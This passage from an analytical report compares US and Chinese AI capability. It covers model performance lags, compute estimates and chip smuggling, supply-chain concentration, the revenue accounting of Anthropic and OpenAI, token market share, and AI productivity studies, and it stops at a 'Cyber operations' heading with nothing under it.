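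Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months is the latest for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It is probably too short now. If the best open-weight model is Chinese, the best Chinese model is at least as good, so the open-closed lag can't be shorter than the US-China lag when both are measured the same way. Six to seven months is a reasonable current figure for both.

### What a lead of 2.7 per cent means

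Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, concluded that the performance gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The percentage compares two scores on Arena, where people see answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) lists the scores as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

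These are Elo scores, a system devised for ranking chess players. Only the difference between two scores, d, has a meaning:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With d at 39 points, the result is 0.556, so voters should prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. That is a modest lead. Dividing 39 by 1,464 to express it as 2.7 per cent is meaningless, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Subtracting 1,000 from every score would change that figure to 8.4 per cent, and adding 1,000 would change it to 1.6 per cent, but the expected share of wins would remain 56 per cent. For Kimi K3's celebrated victory over Fable 5 in front-end coding, by 1,679 to 1,631, the expected share is 57 per cent.

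The Stanford finding is defensible as a statement about what voters prefer. On everyday requests, two strong models often both give a good answer, and voters then choose by style. On harder tasks, the gap that month was larger. In Epoch AI's May data, the strongest Chinese model as of mid-March 2026 was Kimi K2.5, with an ECI of 148.2. It was 9.5 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro and, by the one-point rule, about seven months behind the American frontier.

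Percentage gaps between ordinary test scores have a different problem, which is that they have to shrink as models approach full marks, whatever happens to the models' abilities. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent, based on LiveBench scores of 81.1 for a DeepSeek model and 83.4 for an Anthropic one, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That percentage is well defined, because a zero on LiveBench is meaningful. But DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 marks against 16.6 for Anthropic's, or about 14 per cent more. The gap on this one test is still small, and much smaller than on the broader indices.

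### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these lags compare only models that evaluators could obtain. Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its table lists a Google DeepMind mathematics system as unreleased and gives it no ECI score.

The effect on the lag is simple to write down. If American developers keep a model for h(US) months before release and Chinese developers keep theirs for h(China), then

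lag between models in existence = lag between released models + h(US) − h(China)

If released Chinese models trail released US models by seven months, and developers hold their models back for three months in the United States and one month in China, the lag including unreleased models is nine months. Nobody outside the companies knows the real holding times. Epoch AI expects that leaving out unreleased models makes the gap look smaller than it is. This fits the events of June 2026, when the US government restricted Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. A similar restriction is unlikely to slow a Chinese company that competes by giving its weights away.

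For economic power, the lag between released models is usually the right measure, since a company earns little from a model that customers can't use. Armed forces and intelligence services may get access earlier than the public, or to versions with fewer safeguards, so for military power the lag between all existing models, released or not, may matter more, though nobody can measure it from public data.

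### Four ways to count compute

A follower with a model as good as the leader's still needs chips to run it. Most estimates express compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100e by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

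Counting chips without adjusting for their computing power would overstate China's share. China received about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number between 2022 and mid-2026 but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. The adjustment is still crude, because peak arithmetic ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model is answering requests. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

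An analyst must then decide whom to credit with a chip. The chips in Oracle's data centre at Batam in Indonesia could be credited to Oracle as their owner, to the United States as the owner's home country, to Indonesia as their location, or to the data centre's tenants, which are probably Chinese companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many machines are available over the internet.

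Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI starts with the sales of chip suppliers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, then allocates them to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Ownership is a loose term here, since some data centres have several owners and others are collateral for loans.

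A table of chip ownership leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important actors, because they own almost none of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half. The rest goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, systems for images or biology, and the algorithms that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

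**Location.** Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute was 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The 72 per cent total almost matches the 71 per cent for the five owners by coincidence, since those owners have many data centres abroad and other companies own chips in the United States.

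Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. China's share is 10 per cent when compute is counted by location, and much of the difference arises because the ownership count excludes smuggled chips.

### How much compute China really has

Smuggling is the largest uncertainty in the Chinese figures. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. It made separate estimates for resold chips and for chips that smugglers diverted on the way to a declared buyer abroad, relying on indictments and journalism for the diverted chips. Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of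 exports to China.

The range considerably changes China's estimated share. The median implies about 1.3 million H100e of legal chips. Adding the low estimate brings China's total to 1.6 million, or 8 per cent of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by then. Adding the high estimate brings it to 2.9 million, or nearly 15 per cent.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total that include these chips, both about 2.8 million H100e. Zakaria added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and remote access in April 2026, while Corvino started from the work that China's AI systems do. Their agreement is only limited support for the figure, because Corvino's estimate depends on an assumption about how many chips are in use. He calculated that the work requires a minimum of 558,000 H100e, then assumed that 20 per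 cent of all China's chips are in use at a given moment. He considers 10 to 30 per cent possible; the total would be 5.6 million at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent.

By November 2026, rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's compute, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. They made up a third of its compute in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. That third came to 1.2 million H100 equivalents, about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor account for 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at locations with likely Chinese tenants.

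American law had mostly regulated chips by their location. A rule of 16 November 2026 also regulates them by user, requiring a licence to supply any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100e. Counting chips only by location would miss both the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad and the rule's effect on it.

The American lead over China is much larger in compute than in model quality. The United States hosts about seven times as much compute as China. If China's stock tripled every year, as the world's did in 2025, it would take about 22 months to reach the present American level. Chinese models are only six or seven months behind, partly because of distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to an Institute for Progress analysis cited by Heffernan, a 16-to-1 American advantage in training compute would imply a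 lead of about 13 months, and distillation removes roughly half of that lead. A developer that uses distillation still needs chips to run the finished model.

### Compute use by the five leading developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the five frontier developers with the most compute, all of them American. Its estimates for December 2025 include compute for research, training and inference (running finished models). The table shows each developer's share of the five's combined total, 6.13 million H100e.

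| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% |

The squared shares (809, 668, 377, 264 and 101) sum to an HHI of about 2,220, which gives an effective number of 4.5 developers. This HHI is above the American agencies' threshold of 1,800, but so is the HHI of any five developers, since even equal shares would give 2,000. The Ray-Singer index, which corrects for the number of developers, is only 0.17, so compute is spread fairly evenly among the five.

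The ranking is much less certain than the index. OpenAI's whole range lies inside Google DeepMind's. If DeepMind were at the top of its range and the others at their medians, it would lead comfortably and the HHI would be 2,450. If it were instead at the bottom, it would fall to third place, behind Anthropic, and the HHI would be 2,220 again. An analyst can report with some confidence that concentration is equivalent to that of between four and five equal-sized users, but not which actual user is the largest.

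The width of each range depends on the evidence behind it. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity, which Epoch AI converted into chips, and reports of the company's $16 billion cloud bill give a similar estimate. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because most of its chips were in two well-documented data centres in Memphis. Google and Meta do not publish how they divide their chips between their frontier laboratories and other uses, such as cloud customers and advertising.

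The order of two companies can be clear even when their ranges overlap. OpenAI's and Anthropic's ranges overlap, yet Epoch AI considers Anthropic almost certainly well behind at that date. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40 per cent of OpenAI's.

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic exclude the chips that cloud companies such as Microsoft use to run the two developers' models for the cloud companies' own customers. Including those chips would raise each developer's total by roughly a quarter. The estimates are also a year old, and the capacity of new chips sold doubles every nine months. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100e. Applied to the December figures, that deal alone would raise Anthropic's total to 1.49 million H100e and cut SpaceXAI's to 315,000,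 without changing who owns the chips.

### Chokepoints further up the supply chain

A chokepoint is an input with so few suppliers that one of them can cut others off. Akimitsu calculates the HHI for each layer of the supply chain and finds that concentration rises steeply on the way from the cloud to the raw materials:

| Layer | What it provides | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Rented compute | 1,410 | 7.1 companies |
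| High-bandwidth memory | Fast memory next to the processor | 4,174 | 2.4 companies |
| Advanced packaging | Joining processor and memory in one unit | 8,100 | 1.2 companies |
| Leading-edge lithography | Machines that print the smallest circuits | 10,000 | 1 company |
| Gallium | A metal used in some semiconductors | about 9,800 | 1 country |

The packaging figure is the square of one firm's share, roughly 90 per cent. The gallium figure groups producers by country, so it describes a government's power to stop exports. The lithography figure describes one Dutch company, ASML, and the governments that can give it orders.

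Akimitsu argues that losing an input from suppliers at these points is a greater danger than the price rises their position could allow. The input is usually such a small part of the finished product's cost that even a large price rise would barely affect it, whereas losing the input stops production. The *Financial Times*, as relayed by ChinaTalk, reported that TSMC and Samsung began to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu after the American rule of November 2026, which also tightened checks on chips made for Chinese designers.

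A high index does not guarantee lasting power. China dominates gallium production because it built the refineries, not because the metal is rare. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium ores, and other countries could build their own refineries given time and money, so a ban on gallium exports would lose force over the years. Lithography machines are much harder to copy, and ASML does not ship its most advanced ones to China.

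Chinese chip production has stayed small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the proportion could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as powerful as the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites figures from the Center for a New American Security showing that only an estimated 26 per cent of the chips that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, prints with its 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together and using far more electricity, which is abundant in China. Even so, its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

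Huawei's chip output is small by world standards, but within China it has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of new computing power, at least nominally. If the Chinese military wanted chips that no foreign government could withhold, it would have to start with Huawei's.

### Why a shared input favours the same leaders

Training a frontier model is expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. An actor that has paid to train a model for sale can therefore use it for intelligence work at only the cost of running it, and the same is true of a model trained for intelligence work and later sold. Chips can also be switched between the two uses. They are scarce because AI companies want to expand faster than manufacturers can supply them, as CNAS (2026) documents. A newcomer that has money but no chips already on order can't quickly catch up in either domain.

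A simple model shows how strong the effect might be. Suppose that capability in each domain is the shared input K (models and compute) multiplied by something specific to the domain:

economic capability = K × X
military capability = K × Y

X might stand for customers, products and skilled staff, and Y for sensors, secret data and trained units. If K, X and Y vary independently from one actor to another, the correlation between economic and military capability, both on a logarithmic scale, is

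r = V(K) / √[(V(K) + V(X)) × (V(K) + V(Y))]

where V is the variance of each factor's logarithm, a measure of how much it differs between actors. If all three differ equally, r is 0.5, and the economic ranking is only a moderate guide to the military one. If V(K) is four times as large as the other two, r is 0.8, and the two rankings will mostly agree.

Judging by compute, K seems to differ enormously between states. The United States has seven times as much compute as China, and China has far more than almost every other state. Differences in customers or armed forces would have to be just as large to put a different pair of states in the lead. Among the five American developers, the one with the most compute has less than three times as much as the one with the least, so K has much less effect on their ranking. A company's willingness to work for an army, which is part of Y, could easily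 outweigh its position in compute.

Open-weight models weaken the tendency for the same actors to lead in both domains, because anyone can download a model that is six or seven months behind the frontier. Actors still differ in their access to the newest models and in how many copies they can run. Serving a billion users takes an enormous number of copies, but a small team searching for one flaw in one network may need very few. A state with little compute could therefore do much better at that kind of work than its chip ranking suggests.

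## Revenue, market share and productivity

Revenue is the most direct measure of economic capability available to outsiders because it shows what customers will pay for a developer's models. Anthropic and OpenAI earn far more than any other company whose main business is building models. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The two companies count some sales differently, so the size of Anthropic's lead depends on how an analyst corrects for that.

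### Run rates and recorded revenue

Most headlines about AI revenue give a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. Anthropic's method is similar, except that it multiplies monthly subscription revenue by 12.

Recorded revenue is what a company actually earned over a period. For a company that is growing fast, the two can be very far apart. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, report You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*. If it had risen by the same percentage every day, revenue for the year would have been

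(9 − 1) / ln(9/1) = $3.6 billion

Anthropic actually recorded nearly $4.6 billion in revenue, because growth was faster early in the year. Either way, the December run rate was at least about twice the year's revenue.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Run rate, end of July (Anthropic) and August (OpenAI) | $65 billion | over $40 billion |
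| Run rate, September | $71 billion | almost $50 billion |
| Run rate, 31 October | $81 billion | not reported |

Anthropic's quarterly figures and its last two run rates come from the securities filing for its stock-market listing in November 2026, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Auditors check the annual accounts in such a filing but usually not the quarterly ones. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures reach the press through unnamed people who have seen them. Epoch AI, whose company database collects these reports, grades each as "Confident" or "Likely" and warns that no single entry is completely reliable.

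A run rate is a better guide to a company's current position than recorded revenue, which measures what the company has already earned. Because the industry is growing so fast, comparing one company's run rate with another's annual revenue would be a serious error.

### The same sale in two sets of accounts

Many businesses buy access to a model through their existing account with a cloud company, which bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest on to the developer. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon, and Amazon keeps $16. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the $16 as a marketing cost, which is called gross booking. With net booking, it would record $84 as revenue.

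OpenAI books sales of its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud net, meaning that it records only its share. When a customer pays Microsoft $100 for an OpenAI model, OpenAI records its 20 per cent cut, or $20. Under accounting rules, a company records the full sale if it is the "principal", the company that controls the service and is responsible for delivering it. Anthropic considers itself the principal in its cloud sales because it sets the prices and delivers the service, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal on Azure.

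To convert Anthropic's revenue from gross to net, an analyst needs the share of revenue that comes through cloud companies, c, and the fraction of those sales that they keep, f:

net revenue = gross revenue × (1 − c × f)

Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that cloud sales were $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and that the fees on those sales were about $351 million, or 16 per cent. Subtracting the fees lowers the year's revenue by nearly 8 per cent (0.47 × 0.16), from $4.6 billion to $4.2 billion. The cloud share was 48 per cent in the first half of 2026. If the fee rate has not changed, the same correction lowers Anthropic's third-quarter revenue from $17.0 billion to $15.6 billion, and its lead over OpenAI from $7.0 billion to $5.6 billion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*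 (2026) cites a similar range of 6 to 10 per cent from a person familiar with Anthropic's finances.

The fees may have risen since 2025. Anthropic's payments to all its sales partners grew by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. That increase alone equals 17 per cent of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, although some of the increase went to partners other than cloud companies. Deducting 17 per cent from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would leave $14.1 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion.

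Subtracting fees still doesn't make the two companies' figures fully comparable, because a $100 sale through a cloud company then adds $84 to Anthropic's revenue, while a $100 sale on Azure adds only $20 to OpenAI's. The alternative is to raise OpenAI's figure to what its customers paid, which OpenAI seems to have tried. It told investors at one event that its September run rate was approaching $70 billion, and at another that it was almost $50 billion. The difference came mainly from an attempt at a direct comparison with Anthropic, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026).

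If the higher figure is right, customers were spending almost the same on both companies' models in September, about $70 billion a year each. OpenAI has not published the calculation and has an interest in a high result. But customer spending is the right measure of market position, so Anthropic's lead in the market may be close to zero. Anthropic is clearly ahead in revenue after fees, which is a better measure of how much money each company has to spend.

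Adding up revenue across layers of the supply chain can also count some customers' payments twice. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to a Microsoft disclosure quoted in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At. Much of that money had first come from OpenAI's investors or from its customers, whose payments OpenAI also counts as revenue.

National accounts avoid double counting by using value added, which is revenue minus the cost of inputs bought from other firms. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58 per cent of its $17 billion revenue, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Its value added was therefore at most about $7 billion, before subtracting other inputs, and it made an operating loss of $567 million.

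### Market share by revenue

According to an estimate cited by You and Bye, the whole generative AI market was nearly $200 billion a year in August 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined run rate of $105 billion, or just over half. The rest is hard to divide between companies. Google and Microsoft, for example, build AI into search, advertising and office software, and nobody can say exactly how much of what customers pay is for the AI.

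Chinese developers earn much less. Six leading Chinese firms together make about 10 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to an October 2026 study summarised on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The breakdown appears in the financial news account by 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*:

| Developer | Annualised AI revenue | Share of the eight |
|---|---|---|
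| Anthropic | $65 billion | 56.0% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 34.5% |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | 3.4% |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | 2.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | $1.8 billion | 1.6% |
| Moonshot AI | $1 billion | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion | 0.9% |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 0.7% |

The research firm Rhodium Group also estimated about 10 per cent in September, though it put DeepSeek at only $0.5 billion, as reported in Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026). The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover what customers pay for access to models. They leave out most of what the two companies earn from AI through advertising and other cloud services, so 10 per cent is probably too low for Chinese AI as a whole. The estimate may also go out of date quickly, since Zhipu's run rate grew twentyfold between January and August, by Rhodium's estimate.

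The squared shares in the table sum to an HHI of about 4,350, which corresponds to an effective number of 2.3 developers. This overstates concentration because the table omits Google. If Google's comparable revenue were as high as OpenAI's $40 billion, the HHI would be about 3,060 and the effective number 3.3. Both HHIs are far above 1,800, the US antitrust agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market.

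### Market share by tokens

Counting tokens gives a very different ranking. The best public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models through one interface. Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, reports that at one point in mid-July 2026, Chinese companies had made the five most used models there and six of the top ten.

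Akimitsu calculates a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 1,149 for OpenRouter usage on 20 July, equivalent to 8.7 developers of equal size. The largest developer had 19 per cent of usage and no other reached 16 per cent. When the same usage is grouped by country, China has 66 per cent and the United States 33 per cent, which gives an HHI of at least 5,445. China therefore dominated usage measured in tokens, though no single developer did and another country earned most of the revenue.

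The ranking on OpenRouter also changes quickly. By the week ending 18 August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had reached third place after aggressive price cuts. In September, Exame reported that Chinese models had 46.4 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens and American models 35.7 per cent.

### Why the two shares differ

Price explains much of the difference. A developer's share of spending depends on its share of tokens, t, and its average price per token, p:

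spending shareᵢ = tᵢpᵢ / Σtⱼpⱼ

Anthropic had 14.8 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in September but more than half of the spending, so its customers must have paid, on average, at least 85.2 / 14.8 = 5.8 times as much per token as other companies' customers.

List prices differ even more. In July a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable 5, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Cost per task is a fairer comparison, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same job. Rhodium cites estimates of 4 to 50 cents per task for Chinese models, $1 to $2 for the best GPT models and $2 to $4 for Claude, according to Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026). Many customers evidently consider the American models' lead of six or seven months worth several times the price, at least for their hardest work.

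Chinese chatbots have hundreds of millions of users but bring in little money because most people use them for free. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, and DeepSeek's chatbot has about 130 million. Few people pay for such apps in any country. In the first nine months of 2025, 1.77 million of MiniMax's 27.6 million monthly app users were paying, or 6 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for ChatGPT that year. But Chinese subscribers pay less. A standard plan for MiniMax's video generator costs as little as 55 yuan, or about $8, while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. People who use a company's own app do not go through the OpenRouter marketplace, so free use doesn't explain China's lead there.

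Because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, other companies can also sell access to them and keep the revenue. On 26 August 2026 Zhipu put GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price and released the weights. Twelve other companies were selling access a day later and 26 by 15 September, eight of them at lower prices than Zhipu's. In 20 days, Zhipu's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 per cent. Total use of the model grew by 17 per cent, but the number of tokens Zhipu processed each day fell by 70 per cent. The study estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on its models. Token counts attribute all of this use to the developer, even when an American host earns the money.

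Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines pay only for chips and electricity. Their use doesn't appear in the developer's revenue or in OpenRouter's data, so the true token share of Chinese models could be higher than OpenRouter's figures.

A much larger omission probably skews the data the other way. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to compare models and switch between them easily, and who are likely to care about price. A large company that has settled on one supplier has less reason to use OpenRouter, and can sign a contract with the developer or buy through its cloud account, as the customers behind nearly half of Anthropic's revenue do. OpenRouter also misses everything people type into ChatGPT, which had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026. Akimitsu calls the data a snapshot from one platform, not a census.

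Other samples have their own biases. Among businesses that manage their spending through the company Ramp, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accounted for about 13 per cent of AI spending in September and Anthropic's Claude Fable for about 8 per cent, although Anthropic reports more revenue than OpenAI.

Revenue is a better measure of economic power than token share because it shows how much money a developer can earn and reinvest. Token share better measures how widely people use a developer's models. A table of market shares should give both, and should state whether it credits tokens to the company that trained the model or the one that runs it.

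### How researchers measure productivity

Customers buy AI because they expect to gain more than they pay, and productivity studies try to measure that gain. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, so a person who does the same work in 30 per cent less time is 43 per cent more productive (1 / 0.7 = 1.43). Studies that report time saved therefore cannot be compared directly with studies that report extra output.

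Controlled experiments give the clearest evidence of cause and effect. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers working on large software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but it increased their time by 19 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20 per cent. This is strong evidence against relying on people's own estimates of the time AI saves them, though it reveals little about today's tools because AI agents have improved enormously since early 2025.

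*We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports an attempt by the evaluator METR, which ran that experiment, to repeat it with newer tools. Programmers from the first study now finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent faster, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the figures unreliable and probably too low. A fair comparison group is harder to find as AI becomes more useful, and in this study some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, while others did not submit the tasks on which they most wanted to use it.

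Researchers can also study a tool as a company introduces it. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant at different times. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The less experienced agents gained about 30 per cent, while the most experienced gained little. The study measured real work over months, but it covers one firm and an assistant from before ChatGPT.

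Surveys cover far more workplaces and usually find smaller effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official records of pay and hours. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, but the records showed no detectable effect on their earnings or hours. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

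A large gain on one task can become a small gain for a firm. If writing code takes a third of a programmer's week and AI halves that time, the programmer saves a sixth of the week. The saved time adds nothing to output if the programmer spends it waiting for a colleague's approval.

National accounts cover the whole economy but cannot isolate AI's effect. Statisticians calculate total factor productivity as the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain, so it also includes the effects of better management, busier factories and errors in the data. The accounts can also temporarily understate productivity, because workers who spend months rebuilding their procedures around AI produce less in the meantime, and much of what they create does not count as investment. Free use of a chatbot adds almost nothing to measured output, however much time it saves at home.

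### From a task to the whole economy

Economists estimate the effect on the whole economy with an approximation that follows from a result known as Hulten's theorem:

economy-wide gain ≈ affected share of output × cost saving

If AI affects tasks worth 10 per cent of output and cuts their cost by 30 per cent, the gain is 3 per cent of output (10% × 30%). In an economy with an output of 100, the affected tasks cost 10. With AI they cost 7, and the labour and equipment this frees can produce about 3 more of something else.

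The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The 10 per cent is a share of the value of output, and covers only tasks for which firms actually use AI.
- The 30 per cent is the saving in total cost after paying for the AI. If AI saves only labour, and labour is 60 per cent of a task's cost, a 30 per cent saving in labour lowers the total cost by just 18 per cent.
- Prices are close to costs, so that a task's share of spending reflects its real importance.
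- Freed workers and equipment move to other work that is equally productive.
- AI makes existing work cheaper but doesn't create new products or speed up research.

The result is a one-time rise of 3 per cent in the level of output. If adoption takes ten years, annual growth rises by about 0.3 percentage points over that period.

The approximation also works best for small savings. When a task becomes much cheaper, the total gain depends on whether people can make good use of more of it. In the example, the exact gain is 3.1 per cent if the economy needs the affected tasks in fixed proportion to everything else, and 3.6 per cent if spending on them stays at 10 per cent of the total. If AI cut their cost by 90 per cent, the simple formula would give a gain of 9 per cent. The exact gain would be 9.9 per cent with fixed proportions, but 26 per cent with a constant share of spending. The choice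 between these assumptions therefore matters little for modest tools, but it largely determines the estimate for AI that could do nearly all of a job.

In the best-known application, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect 4.6 per cent of tasks over ten years and reduce their cost by about 14 per cent, for a total productivity gain of roughly 0.7 per cent. The inputs are more open to dispute than the multiplication, because they rest on early experiments with chatbots and on an estimate of how many tasks firms could profitably automate. Both inputs look too low for agents that complete a day's work alone.

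### Who gains without owning a model

A seller's revenue and a user's gain can move in opposite directions. If an AI subscription costs a firm $200 a month and saves $500 worth of an employee's time, the developer receives $200 and the firm gains $300. If competition then forces the price down to $50, the developer's revenue falls by three quarters and the firm's gain rises to $450, while the total benefit stays at $500.

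According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that lower prices reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, money that its customers kept. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, said in June that Coinbase had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM models. That saving lowered the measured size of the AI market, but Coinbase was better off if the cheaper models did the work equally well.

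A country or firm can therefore gain a great deal from AI without owning a model, and adoption data give a first indication of which ones are gaining. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated the share of working-age people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates came first with 64 per cent and Singapore second with 61 per cent, though neither has a frontier developer. The United States, where the leading developers are based, came 24th with 28 per cent.

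In these figures, a person who asks one question counts the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. Spending follows a different pattern, and Reuters reported that customers in the United States accounted for nearly two thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025. The United States has a smaller proportion of users than Singapore, but American businesses probably use the most expensive models much more intensively. Neither usage nor spending measures productivity, since a firm can spend heavily on AI and gain little.

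Adoption by firms is just as uneven. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2025) found that 20 per cent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. National figures ranged from 42 per cent in Denmark to 5 per cent in Romania, and large firms were about three times as likely to use AI as small ones. Survey results depend on which firms researchers ask and what they count as use, as the gap between Eurostat's 20 per cent and the 70 per cent in the survey of executives illustrates.

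According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026 provided 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, has been trying to replace Claude with its own models.

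## Cyber operations

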